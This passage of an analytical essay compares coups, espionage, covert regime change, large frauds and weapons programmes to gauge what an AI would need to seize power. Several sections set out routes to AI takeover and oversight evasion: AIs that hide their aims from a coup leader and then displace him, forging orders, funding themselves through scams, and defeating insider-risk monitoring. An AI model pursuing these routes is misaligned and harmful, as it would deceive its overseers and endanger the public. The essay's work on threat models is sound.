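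The coordination game can account for these objections. In the example of the colonel, joining a successful coup was worth 2 to him. If the new ruler is so unwelcome that it is worth only 0.2, he joins when 0.2p > 3(1 − p), so he must be about 94% sure that the coup will win. If it is worth nothing, he never joins. His colleagues can work this out too, so none of them expects the others to join, and the plotters' announcement fails however well they phrase it.

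Most officers would presumably put rule by an AI near the bottom of this scale, so the critics are probably right that an AI could not win over a human army in its own name. Their argument does not apply to machine soldiers, and it is much weaker if the AI works through a general or a president, because human soldiers then only have to accept that person.

### When the AIs act for themselves

Forethought is mainly concerned with humans who use AI to seize power, and its argument doesn't assume that the AIs have goals of their own. An AI acting for itself would need some of the same things a human leader needs, but would lack some of the leader's advantages.

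| What past coups needed | A leader using AI | An AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow plotters who keep the secret | Few, if AIs do the planning | Other AIs, plus any humans it needs as a front |
| Authority to give orders | Often comes with the leader's office | Forged orders, or an official who gives them |
| Troops | Human soldiers, or machines he commands or hacks | Machines it already runs or can hack |
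| Other units that stand aside | Needed while humans hold enough force to stop him | Needed too, and harder to get if its role is known |
| A ruler people will accept | The leader himself | A human figurehead, or enough force to do without one |
| Officials and workers afterwards | Needed until AIs can replace them | Needed until AIs can replace them |

The biggest difference is that an AI lacks a president's authority, which leads troops to presume that an order to enter the capital is lawful. An AI could forge orders, but it would then have to keep the supposed sender from denying them, much as the Turkish plotters needed to silence Erdogan and failed.

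Forethought mentions an easier route only briefly. A leader might stage a coup with AIs that he wrongly believes are loyal to him. The coup could succeed until the AIs took power from him. The leader would choose the moment, serve as the figurehead and win over the army himself, so the AIs would not have to persuade soldiers that an AI should rule. They would have to be useful enough for him to rely on and would have to hide their aims from anyone who tested them.

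Forethought compares secret loyalties, which someone deliberately plants in an AI, to the deception that safety researchers fear might arise by accident in training. A military that bought either kind of system would face much the same problem of detecting the hidden aim. An AI that could pass the military's tests might therefore end up in control of a state even if it had less political skill than Chun or Yeltsin.

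## Intelligence services, their spies and their covert operations

An AI that hid its aims from the military using it would be like a spy inside an organisation that trusts him while he works for someone else. Intelligence services have long experience of running and catching spies. They have also tried many times to change foreign governments without holding office in them, and an AI with no official post would have to start from the same position. Researchers have counted cases of both spying and attempts to change governments.

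### How long spies last

In 1985 the US Navy learned that John Walker, a radioman who handled its coded messages, had been spying for 20 years. The Defense Department responded by founding a research centre, PERSEREC, which keeps a database on espionage by Americans. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in it. Most passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to, but some leaked to the press or broke export laws.

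| How long they spied | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| 1 year to just under 5 | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Of these spies, 44% lasted less than a year and about a quarter lasted five years or more. The share with long careers fell from 37% in the first group to 18% in the last, which Herbig finds heartening. Some of that fall is probably not real, because Herbig groups spies by when they began. A spy who began in 2012 could not have completed five years by 2015, and others who began after 1990 may still have been spying when the count ended.

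Few of these spies got rich. Herbig has payment data for 172 people, of whom 94 received nothing and only four received a million dollars or more. About half of the unpaid were caught before they could deliver anything, and another quarter acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money.

Getting secrets often took little skill. Randy Jeffries had no security clearance and had worked for two months as a messenger at a company that transcribed congressional testimony. His duties included tearing up classified pages, and he took a stack of them home. He was much worse at avoiding detection. The FBI noticed him visiting the Soviet Military Office, and its agents posed as Soviet buyers and arrested him.

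Of the 207 spies whose start in espionage Herbig could trace, foreign intelligence services recruited only 57. Another 120 volunteered, and friends or relatives recruited 30. Surveillance and tips make up about 60% of the known ways investigators detected these spies, though that figure is rough because agencies keep many of their methods secret.

These numbers cover only spies who were detected. Herbig has no doubt that there are others, and they probably include many of the best. The database therefore makes spies look clumsier, and their careers shorter, than they really are. FBI stings add to this bias because they catch people who never found a real buyer. Anyone who used the 209 cases to estimate how long a capable AI could stay hidden would probably guess too low.

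### What Aldrich Ames had and what the KGB gave him

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was one of Herbig's four millionaires. In April 1985 he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000. He was then in charge of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations, so he knew the identities of nearly all its agents in the Soviet Union. He gave their names to the KGB, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

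Ames's job at the CIA gave him access to the files, so he didn't have to break into anything. The CIA had even approved his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The KGB supplied most of the other help he needed. It paid him about $2.5 million, arranged places where he could leave documents, and fed the CIA false explanations for the loss of its agents. It also belonged to a state that could arrest the people he named, and without that power the names would have been of little use.

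Ames was often careless. He drank heavily, and he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. The CIA began looking into its loss of agents in 1986, but the team was small and worked slowly, and Ames passed two polygraph tests. Investigators eventually identified him partly by matching his bank deposits to the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat.

Ames's case refutes the claim that only a master spy could survive for almost nine years inside an intelligence agency. It gives much less support to the claim that an AI with his skill could do as much harm. An AI working for a foreign state might have that state's intelligence service behind it, as Ames did, but one working for itself would have to find its own use for whatever it learned.

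### Spies as a base rate for AI companies

In *AI 2027*'s security supplement, Dean uses spies to estimate how well AI companies can keep secrets. He assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access to the leading US company's most valuable research are leaking it to China, either as spies or under coercion. He considers this rate roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, where it would mean about five spies among the thousand most important employees.

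In Dean's scenario, the share rises to 1% in 2026, and the company later cuts the number of people with access to about 200 and then to 100. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%, among 200 people and 39% among 100. Reducing access lowers the risk, but only very deep cuts make a leak unlikely.

The result depends heavily on the reference class. Millions of Americans have held security clearances since 1947, and Herbig's database has 209 names, so a rate based on everyone with a clearance would be below 1 in 10,000, at least fifty times lower than Dean's rate. The Manhattan Project is probably the closer match, since a leading AI company would attract far more spies than an average government office. But it was a single project, and many of its spies sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was then a US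 ally. Its count is also not final, since historians identified one of the spies at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

### Treating the model as an insider

Dean's estimate is about humans who steal from AI companies. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applies the comparison to the AIs themselves. He proposes that companies treat advanced models as they already treat powerful employees. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice, and that companies have spent decades learning to limit the damage.

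Most of Nadella's rules would be familiar to a security officer. The controls on what a model can access and do should sit outside the model. Every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can alter. No model should verify its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, highlights his advice to "trust the model the least".

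Under Nadella's comparison, no one has to say how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, because a company would apply the rules to any model with access to something important. The spy cases support this approach. A messenger could walk off with classified testimony and a mediocre officer could expose a whole network, more because of their access than their ability.

But the usual ways of catching a human spy depend on the spy having a life outside work. Investigators could examine Ames's bank accounts. Hassan Abujihaad, a former Navy signalman who passed on the plans of a battle group, had a roommate who told investigators how Abujihaad had reacted to the arrest of one of his contacts. Investigators can also look for a motive, such as debt, a grudge or loyalty to another country. A model has no roommate, debts or homeland, so investigators would have to look in its training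 to find out why it had done something.

A company can record everything a model produces and run copies of it through thousands of invented situations to see what they do. The CIA could give Ames a polygraph test, but it couldn't record everything he said and did, or test copies of him to see how often they would offer to sell secrets to a Soviet diplomat.

A complete record is only useful if somebody can interpret it. An employer knows far more about what a model has done than about what any employee has done, but may understand less about why. Nadella concedes that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. He wants companies to insist on seeing the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but warns that it is unreliable because developers don't know how to make it consistently faithful. Using other models as monitors helps, but can leave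 a company with what he calls "nested black boxes".

Human and AI insiders also differ in how the risk is spread. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being a spy. It should expect about five spies, and has a more than 99% chance of having at least one. Now suppose it uses 1,000 copies of one model, with a 0.5% chance that training gave the model a hidden aim. The expected number of copies with that aim is also five, but the company will almost certainly have either none or 1,000. (This leaves out attackers who tamper with a single copy.) Splitting up secrets so that no employee sees everything works well against five spies but poorly against 1,000 copies with the same hidden aim. Nadella's rule that no important outcome should depend on one model protects better against that risk, provided the models don't share the same fault.

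### Changing a government from outside

Intelligence services have also tried to replace governments. For *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) searched US archives and counted 64 covert American attempts, including failures, and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989. An attempt counts as covert if the United States did not intend to acknowledge its role publicly. O'Rourke said on the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she required at least three government documents for each case and had probably missed some attempts.

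The side the United States backed came to power in 25 of the 64 covert cases, or 39%. The overt attempts succeeded about two-thirds of the time, though six cases are too few to show much. O'Rourke counts a whole campaign as one case, so the success rate for individual operations must have been lower than 39%. For example, she counts Cuba from 1960 to 1968 as a single failure, although it includes the Bay of Pigs invasion, a programme of assassination attempts and several attempted coups.

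Some methods worked much better than others. According to figures O'Rourke gave on the podcast, the American side came to power in 12 of 16 cases of election meddling but only 4 of 35 cases of support for armed rebels. None of the three assassination attempts succeeded. Many of the parties favoured in the elections were already ahead in the polls and might have won without help.

Success rates also varied with the target. O'Rourke put them at about 70% against American allies, 43% against non-aligned states and 10% against Soviet allies. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, note that the United States failed in its first eighteen attempts to overthrow hostile governments. Its first success against such a government came in 1989, in Afghanistan.

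Even with a superpower's budget and a large professional service, then, covert operations did not usually succeed. O'Rourke partly blames secrecy. Leaders who wanted to be able to deny an operation gave vague orders, supervised it badly and tended to abandon their local allies, while the target government was hunting for plots. Copies of an AI might coordinate with one another better than the CIA did with its exiles and rebels, but an AI that relied on such allies would still be working with people who had their own aims.

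A capable actor could do better than 39%, because that figure partly reflects how much risk the people in charge would accept, as with coups. Washington took on operations with poor odds because they were cheap and others would do most of the fighting.

The United States could also withstand being found out. O'Rourke reports that in 70% of her cases somebody accused it of involvement at the time, and it went on to try again elsewhere. This ability to survive exposure and dozens of failures is a large part of a superpower's advantage. An AI whose developer could shut it down after one failed plot would lack this ability, even if it planned operations as well as the CIA.

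Successful regime changes often brought the United States less than it had hoped for. According to Rovner and colleagues, governments it put in power were as likely as those it left alone to get into a militarised dispute with it over the next ten years, and no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations. When an attempt failed, the surviving government became more hostile. Downes and O'Rourke (2016) looked beyond American cases in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* and found that imposing a new regime damages relations more often than it improves them.

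Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that nearly half of all leaders installed by foreign powers later lose office by force. A US-backed coup overthrew Guatemala's elected government in 1954, and the military regime that followed presided over a 36-year civil war that killed an estimated 200,000 people. In the Dominican Republic, US-backed plotters killed the dictator Rafael Trujillo in 1961, but his son took power instead of them.

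Removing a ruler is also easier than replacing a regime. After US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, Alexander Downes suggested that the operation might turn out to have removed the leader without fully changing the regime, according to Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026).

Takeover means lasting control, so these aftermaths matter more for the comparison with AI than the 39% figure does. A ruler who owes his position to an outsider still has to satisfy his army and his public, and may turn against his sponsor to do so. An AI that helped a politician into office would face the same risk.

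## Large frauds as a measure of gaining money by deception

The CIA paid for its covert operations out of a government budget. An AI without a state's backing would have to raise its own money, and the obvious way to do that, apart from theft by hacking, is to deceive people. Large frauds give some idea of how much money people have obtained mainly by lying, how long the deception lasted and how many accomplices they needed.

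### Four frauds

The reported size of a fraud usually includes money that never existed. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the deposits of later ones. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* calls it a $65 billion fraud, but much of that sum was fictitious profit on his clients' statements. The amounts recovered for his victims better indicate how much real money he took in. Insurance Journal's *Bernard Madoff’s Victims Collect $4.3B as US Government Fund Completes Payouts* (2025) reports $4.3 billion from a government fund and $14.72 billion from the trustee who liquidated his firm, about $19 billion in total.

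The same gap appears at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the total damage at about €24 billion, while prosecutors estimated that the fraud cost banks €3.1 billion (Euronews, 2022). Most of the difference is presumably the fall in the value of Wirecard's shares, which cost shareholders money without giving any to the deceivers.

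US prosecutors say officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. OneCoin was a fake cryptocurrency that recruiters sold online and in person for commission. US prosecutors say it took in more than $4 billion.

| Fraud | Money taken | Time before exposure | Insiders | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | About $19 billion | At least 16 years | Madoff and a small back-office staff | Clients withdrew money in the 2008 financial crisis, and he confessed |
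| Wirecard | About €3.1 billion | About 5 years | Three managers on trial, a fourth in hiding | A special audit, then a direct check with the banks |
| 1MDB | More than $4.5 billion | About 6 years | Fund officials, a well-connected financier, the prime minister, some bankers | Leaked documents, then a lost election |
| OneCoin | More than $4 billion | About 3 years | Two founders and a large sales network, many of whom believed in the product | Investigations in several countries, after which one founder vanished |

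A few insiders can bring in billions over several years, but much less of the money is free to spend. Madoff had to keep paying clients who wanted to withdraw, and the trustee later sued many of them to recover the money. Wirecard was losing money and used its loans largely to stay in business. In September 2026 the judges in the Wirecard trial warned the three defendants that the court could confiscate their gains. The sums in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* add up to about €46 million, or 1.5% of what the banks lost, not counting any gains by the executive in hiding or by middlemen. An AI that secretly ran such a company could also spend the loans on servers, so its usable share might be much higher.

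### How Wirecard gained trust

The trial had not finished by early December 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denies the charges and says that others diverted real profits without his knowledge. The presiding judge has said the court found no sign of the business that supposedly produced those profits. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin* (Jakubeit, 2021) reconstructs how the company persuaded people that this business existed.

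Wirecard began as a real company, founded in 1999 and listed on the stock exchange in 2005. In 2008 representatives of a shareholders' association accused it of manipulating its balance sheet. Wirecard answered with a special report by EY, one of the world's largest audit firms, which then became its regular auditor. The accusers turned out to have bet on a fall in the share price, which damaged their credibility. EY approved the company's accounts without reservation for every year from 2009 to 2018.

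Wirecard also owned a German bank, whose licence allowed the group to issue cards and process payments for Visa and Mastercard in Europe. It had no such licence in much of Asia, so it said that local partners handled payments there for it. Such partnerships are common in the industry. In 2016 and early 2017, three of Wirecard's partners accounted for about half of its reported revenue and more than 90% of its reported profit.

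To explain where the money from its fake profits was, Wirecard said a trustee was holding about €1 billion of its partner revenue from 2016 to 2018 in escrow accounts in the Philippines. Over the same period, its subsidiaries received only €85 million in cash from the three partners, while Wirecard lent the partners about €250 million. Wirecard convinced EY for years that this arrangement was normal. The rest of the business was losing money, but Wirecard published only group-wide figures, so outsiders couldn't see the losses.

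Success then brought Wirecard more trust. Its reported profits more than quadrupled between 2013 and 2018, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading shares. For a time its market value was higher than Deutsche Bank's.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, sided with Wirecard. In January 2019 the *Financial Times*, drawing on a whistleblower, reported that a Wirecard accountant had used forged contracts. BaFin responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, which it had never done for any company, and by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Jakubeit attributes this response to bias towards a national champion under attack from abroad. BaFin did ask Germany's accounting watchdog to examine the books, but the watchdog had only 15 employees.

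Under pressure from investors, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival of EY, for a special audit, which reportedly took about 40 people. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify most of the profits for 2016 to 2018. EY then asked the Philippine banks directly for the first time whether they held €1.9 billion for Wirecard, and found that they did not. The company filed for insolvency eight weeks after KPMG's report.

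### What the forgers had besides skill

The Wirecard fraud required forging contracts and bank balances, inventing a plausible business, and answering auditors' and journalists' questions. An AI that writes well and keeps track of many documents might do most of that. But the forgeries can't have been very good, since one direct question to the banks exposed them. Wirecard survived because for years nobody asked that question, and they held back because the company had a stock exchange listing, a bank, a decade of clean audits and a home state that was proud of it.

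*What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?* (Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, 2020) finds that all five lines of defence failed: the company's internal controls, its supervisory board, its auditor EY, the bodies that oversee accounts and audits, and BaFin. The five were never independent, because EY's approval made the other checks seem less necessary. Their failure therefore doesn't show that the deceivers were clever enough to beat five separate checks.

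Madoff relied even more on his standing. Many of his clients came to him through friends, clubs and charities, and regulators knew him as a former head of Nasdaq. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* describes five investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over 16 years. The SEC's inspector general concluded that inexperienced staff never took the basic steps that would have shown whether he was running a Ponzi scheme.

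These cases therefore don't support the claim that an AI with Wirecard's skill at forgery could borrow €3 billion. A new company with the same documents and no history would probably have had to prove that its money existed. Still, skill and endowment are harder to separate here than in the case of Cortés, because deception produced some of Wirecard's endowment. Its reported profits got it into the DAX, which made the profits more believable. An AI could try to build trust in the same way, but it would take years, and Wirecard started with a real business. Working through an established company with a licence and clean accounts would be quicker.

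### Frauds that nobody finds

Unlike conquerors, fraudsters usually become famous when they fail. Those in the table's four cases may all have been unusually unlucky or careless, so it matters how many frauds are never discovered.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many corporate frauds go undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest US audit firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Its clients had to find new auditors and came under extra scrutiny from others as well. If these companies had been committing fraud as often as other companies, any additional frauds found among them show how many were going unnoticed elsewhere.

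Suppose, for illustration, that frauds came to light at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, at least 9% of the other companies were cheating too, and normal scrutiny caught at most a third of them. The share caught would be lower if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds. The actual estimate is also about a third. Dyck and his co-authors infer that, on average, 10% of large US public companies are committing securities fraud in any year.

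The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were worse, normal scrutiny catches more than a third of frauds. "Fraud" is also a broad term here, since the measures include misreporting and alleged misconduct that no court has confirmed.

Most hidden frauds are probably much smaller than the four in the table. *Fraud Power Laws* finds that the largest 20% of detected misstatements account for 92% of the total amount misstated. A Ponzi scheme is also hard to hide forever because it runs out of money when withdrawals exceed deposits, whereas a company that has exaggerated one year's profit can quietly correct it later. Some frauds that count as undetected are also caught later, as Wirecard would have counted as undetected in 2017. The finding that two-thirds of frauds go undetected is therefore some evidence that an AI could profit from modest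 frauds for years, but poor evidence that many frauds as large as Madoff's were never caught.

### Many small deceptions

A fraudster who has no reputation can use someone else's. In business email fraud, a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and gets an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. The employee already trusts the supplier or manager, so the criminal needs no audits or licences of their own.

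The FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, received reports of $3 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2025, $8.6 billion from investment scams and $929 million from romance scams. Reported ransomware losses were only $32.3 million, according to CyberScoop. Ransomware victims often don't report attacks, and the damage goes well beyond the ransom, but criminals evidently get far more money by deceiving people than by locking their files.

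Scam compounds are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where traffickers force people to run online scams. UN News (2026) cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers across the region, and of revenue above $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong countries, which have about three-quarters of the compounds. Worldwide revenue may be around $64 billion. UN Geneva's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gives an earlier estimate of at least 120,000 people forced to do this work in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

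Dividing $43.8 billion by 300,000 workers gives about $146,000 per worker, or $73 an hour if each works 2,000 hours a year. This is very rough, because the two estimates come from different sources and captives probably work longer hours. Even so, it suggests that an AI able to replace these workers would pay for itself if its computing cost less than a few tens of dollars an hour. The work also requires only modest skill, since the compounds get these results from people who never chose the job. An AI wouldn't need the guards and fences that hold human workers captive, but it would still need a way to collect and move the money. Its income would not keep growing in proportion to its number of copies, because more scammers would be competing for the same victims.

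METR used business email fraud to estimate an AI's possible income in its 2024 analysis of rogue replication, a scenario in which AI agents copy themselves and pay for their own computers. It concluded that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of that fraud market.

Five percent of the losses reported to the FBI for 2025 is about $150 million. Reaching METR's figure requires adding victims who live abroad or never report their losses. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so one might multiply the reported losses by four, then double the result for unreported cases. Both multipliers are guesses, but together they give a market of about $24 billion, 5% of which is $1.2 billion.

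The 5% share is also an assumption, and the least certain part of the calculation. It depends on AI agents being able to compete with experienced criminals and get the stolen money out of the banking system, and on banks and companies adapting too slowly to stop them. Thieves also keep less than victims lose, because banks sometimes recall payments and money launderers take a cut. But the conclusion doesn't require a share as high as 5%. Even 1% of reported losses is $30 million a year, enough to rent about 1,700 AI chips around the clock if each rents for $2 an hour.

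For 2025, the FBI counted AI-enabled fraud separately for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime that year. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls these AI figures a floor, which is reasonable, since many victims can't tell whether they were dealing with an AI. The average loss in the AI cases was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, although this may only mean that criminals use AI most in the kinds of scam that already paid best.

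These figures show that AI is useful to scammers, but not that an AI has earned money for itself, because they don't distinguish scams that an AI ran from scams in which a person used AI to write a message or imitate a voice. In either case, somebody presumably had to own the account that received the money.

### From money to power

How much money a takeover would need depends on the route. The highest level of hacking operation in RAND's classification has a budget of up to $1 billion. The real money in Madoff's scheme would have covered about nineteen of these, though not the access that states build up over decades. Ghana's 1981 coup needed ten soldiers and presumably very little cash. The United States spends nearly a trillion dollars a year on its military, about fifteen times the estimated revenue of the world's scam industry, so no AI could outspend it with the proceeds of fraud.

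None of the four frauds bought lasting power. 1MDB came closest. Investigators traced hundreds of millions of dollars from the fund to the bank accounts of Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, whose coalition spent heavily on the 2013 election and won. The coalition lost the next election, in 2018, and Najib later went to prison. Even this fraud was more a result of political power than a source of it, because Najib was already prime minister when it began, and his position gave him and his associates access to the fund's money.

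Exposure also destroys a fraudster's position quickly. Wirecard's shares lost about 60% of their value within minutes after the company admitted that the bank balances might be false. An AI could avoid this by spending the money on computers, or on people who would stay loyal for their own reasons, before anyone noticed the fraud, and Wirecard's five years would have been plenty of time to do so.

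The scam compounds have lasted even though they are widely known. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) includes survivors' accounts of border officials who helped the recruiters, and of threats and extortion by police. If the operators are paying officials for protection, the money lets them keep operating but doesn't give them the power to govern. An AI might similarly want local officials to leave a building full of servers uninspected.

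## State weapons programmes as a measure of research effort

Even with money from fraud, an AI could not get a new weapon of mass destruction until somebody developed it. Analysts can estimate how much research that takes from what governments have put into nuclear and biological weapons. Some AI companies' safety policies refer to state programmes for similar reasons.

| Programme | Size | Years | Outcome |
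|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States, nuclear) | About 500,000 people in total; $1.89 billion | 1942 to 1945 | Four bombs built by August 1945 |
| Soviet biological programme | Tens of thousands of people at its height; cost uncertain | 1920s to early 1990s | A large stockpile |
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme | Thousands of people; cost uncertain | 1981 to 1991 | No bomb |
| Aum Shinrikyo (Japanese religious sect) | Few relevant specialists; wealth of perhaps a billion dollars | 1990 to 1995 | Failed biological attacks; a chemical attack that killed 13 people |

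The Manhattan Project is the only one of these programmes whose cost is known at all precisely. The figure of 500,000 people, from Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, covers everyone who ever worked on it. Turnover was high, so far fewer worked on it at any one time. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from defectors and scientists who talked after it ended. Aum was rich, but its wealth doesn't show how much it spent on weapons.

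### Scientists and factories

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the project's spending by site to the end of 1945. In the dollars of the time, it divides roughly as follows:

| Spending | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge and Hanford, the main production sites | 1,578 | 83.5% |
| Special materials and heavy water plants | 130 | 6.9% |
| Los Alamos, plus "research and development" | 144 | 7.6% |
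| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |

The Manhattan Project would still have cost about $1.75 billion, or 92% of the actual total, if an AI had done for free all the work of Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, and all the separate research and development. It would also have needed almost as many builders and almost as much steel and electricity. According to Veterans Breakfast Club, the project was using more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943, and Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electrical power.

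An AI as good as the Los Alamos physicists would therefore supply only a small part of the effort that produced the bomb. It also wouldn't have sped the project up much, because construction takes time however many copies of an AI are available, as does the waiting in a hacking operation.

This split understates how much of the effort was intellectual work. Brookings sorts the costs by site, so Oak Ridge's total includes $27 million for a laboratory. Counting that money as research raises the research share to only 9%. But the plant costs also include the pay of the engineers who designed the factories, and an AI could have done some of that design work.

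Better research might also have reduced how much the project had to build. Oak Ridge had three production plants using different processes, because nobody knew at the start which would work best. The second most expensive cost $478 million, a quarter of the project's budget and more than three times what it spent on research. An AI able to identify the best process in advance might have saved more on construction than on scientists. Most of the cost would have remained, though, and only a government could have paid it in wartime.

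### What held the other programmes back

Factories matter less in biology, where much of the equipment has civilian uses and is sold openly. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that biological weapons are harder to make than officials have often concluded, because officials overlook intangible obstacles, above all the difficulty of creating knowledge inside a programme and getting it to the people who need it. If she is right, an AI that could supply this knowledge would remove a much larger obstacle in biology than it would have for the Manhattan Project.

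But she thinks documents can't convey the most important knowledge, called tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* includes an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists measured the quality of sapphire crystals and reported results so good that Western scientists suspected them of lying. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Russian scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts how he hung the crystal from a thread greased with oil from human skin, instead of the animal grease they had used. The British team needed about a year of practice to match his results.

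Scientists who move into weapons work have to acquire a lot of such knowledge. When the Soviet Union opened a new biological institute in the 1970s, it hired leading civilian specialists and had experienced weapons scientists train them. The specialists still took about five years to learn the work. American scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that their programme, which started with no experience but had help from top universities, took about two decades to reach the same point. In nuclear work, a civilian physicist reportedly needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

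These figures are recollections, and the American one reflects how the programme was run as well as how hard the work was. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, describes an American programme that had low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisations. A better-run programme might have learned the same things sooner. The Soviet programme suffered from rigid central planning, shortages and political interference. Its staff concentrated on following the correct procedures, and some faked results. According to a defector, it still produced hundreds of tons of material.

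Secrecy makes organisation harder, especially in small programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that the managers of a hidden programme keep teams apart, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague has already solved the problem. These managers also promote people for loyalty, and in South Africa's biological programme a dentist ended up running one of the facilities.

In Iraq, too, loyal officials replaced competent ones. She says that Iraq and Libya bought equipment for making nuclear material and left it in its delivery crates, because they had nobody who could use it and couldn't make the missing parts. Eden and colleagues cite a study by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who found that scientists in both countries were afraid of their dictators and gave them unrealistic timetables. But the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme, so nobody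 knows whether it would eventually have succeeded despite bad management.

Aum Shinrikyo had the same problems without a state to protect it. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after failing to gain influence through elections. Its first biological attacks went unnoticed, and another in 1993 injured nobody. Its staff had little or no relevant expertise and had to start learning again each time they changed direction. They also lost know-how when the sect moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid detection. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, stressed the need for a "hands-on feel" for laboratory work.

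Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum is therefore evidence that a rich group can fall far short of mass killing and still do serious harm, so an AI that could do no better than Aum would still be dangerous.

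Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer raised a good objection to drawing comfort from these cases: dictators and cults may be bad managers, and the next group to try might be better run. An AI would avoid some of their mistakes. Its copies could share information freely without fear of informers, and it would have no reason to choose a laboratory head for loyalty over expertise. But if it relied on human technicians, it would have to hide its purpose from them, and would face the same conflict between keeping a secret and sharing knowledge.

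### Can an AI teach the missing skills?

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treat very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that people learn basic laboratory techniques in days or weeks and whole procedures in weeks or months, and that only expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure nobody has described before, takes years. They also note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

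The sapphire story supports both sides. The trick fits into one sentence, so it was tacit only in the sense that nobody had told the British team. But after hearing it, the team still needed a year of practice. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology has already made some tacit knowledge easier to pass on. AI might extend this by answering learners' questions as they come up. The number of biology graduates doesn't show that AI can do this, because most of them had teachers beside them.

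Researchers have tested the idea directly by giving AI to beginners. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two small laboratory pilots from 2025. One, with eight people, found no evidence that AI helped. The other randomly assigned ten people to work with or without AI. The AI group tended to do better, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

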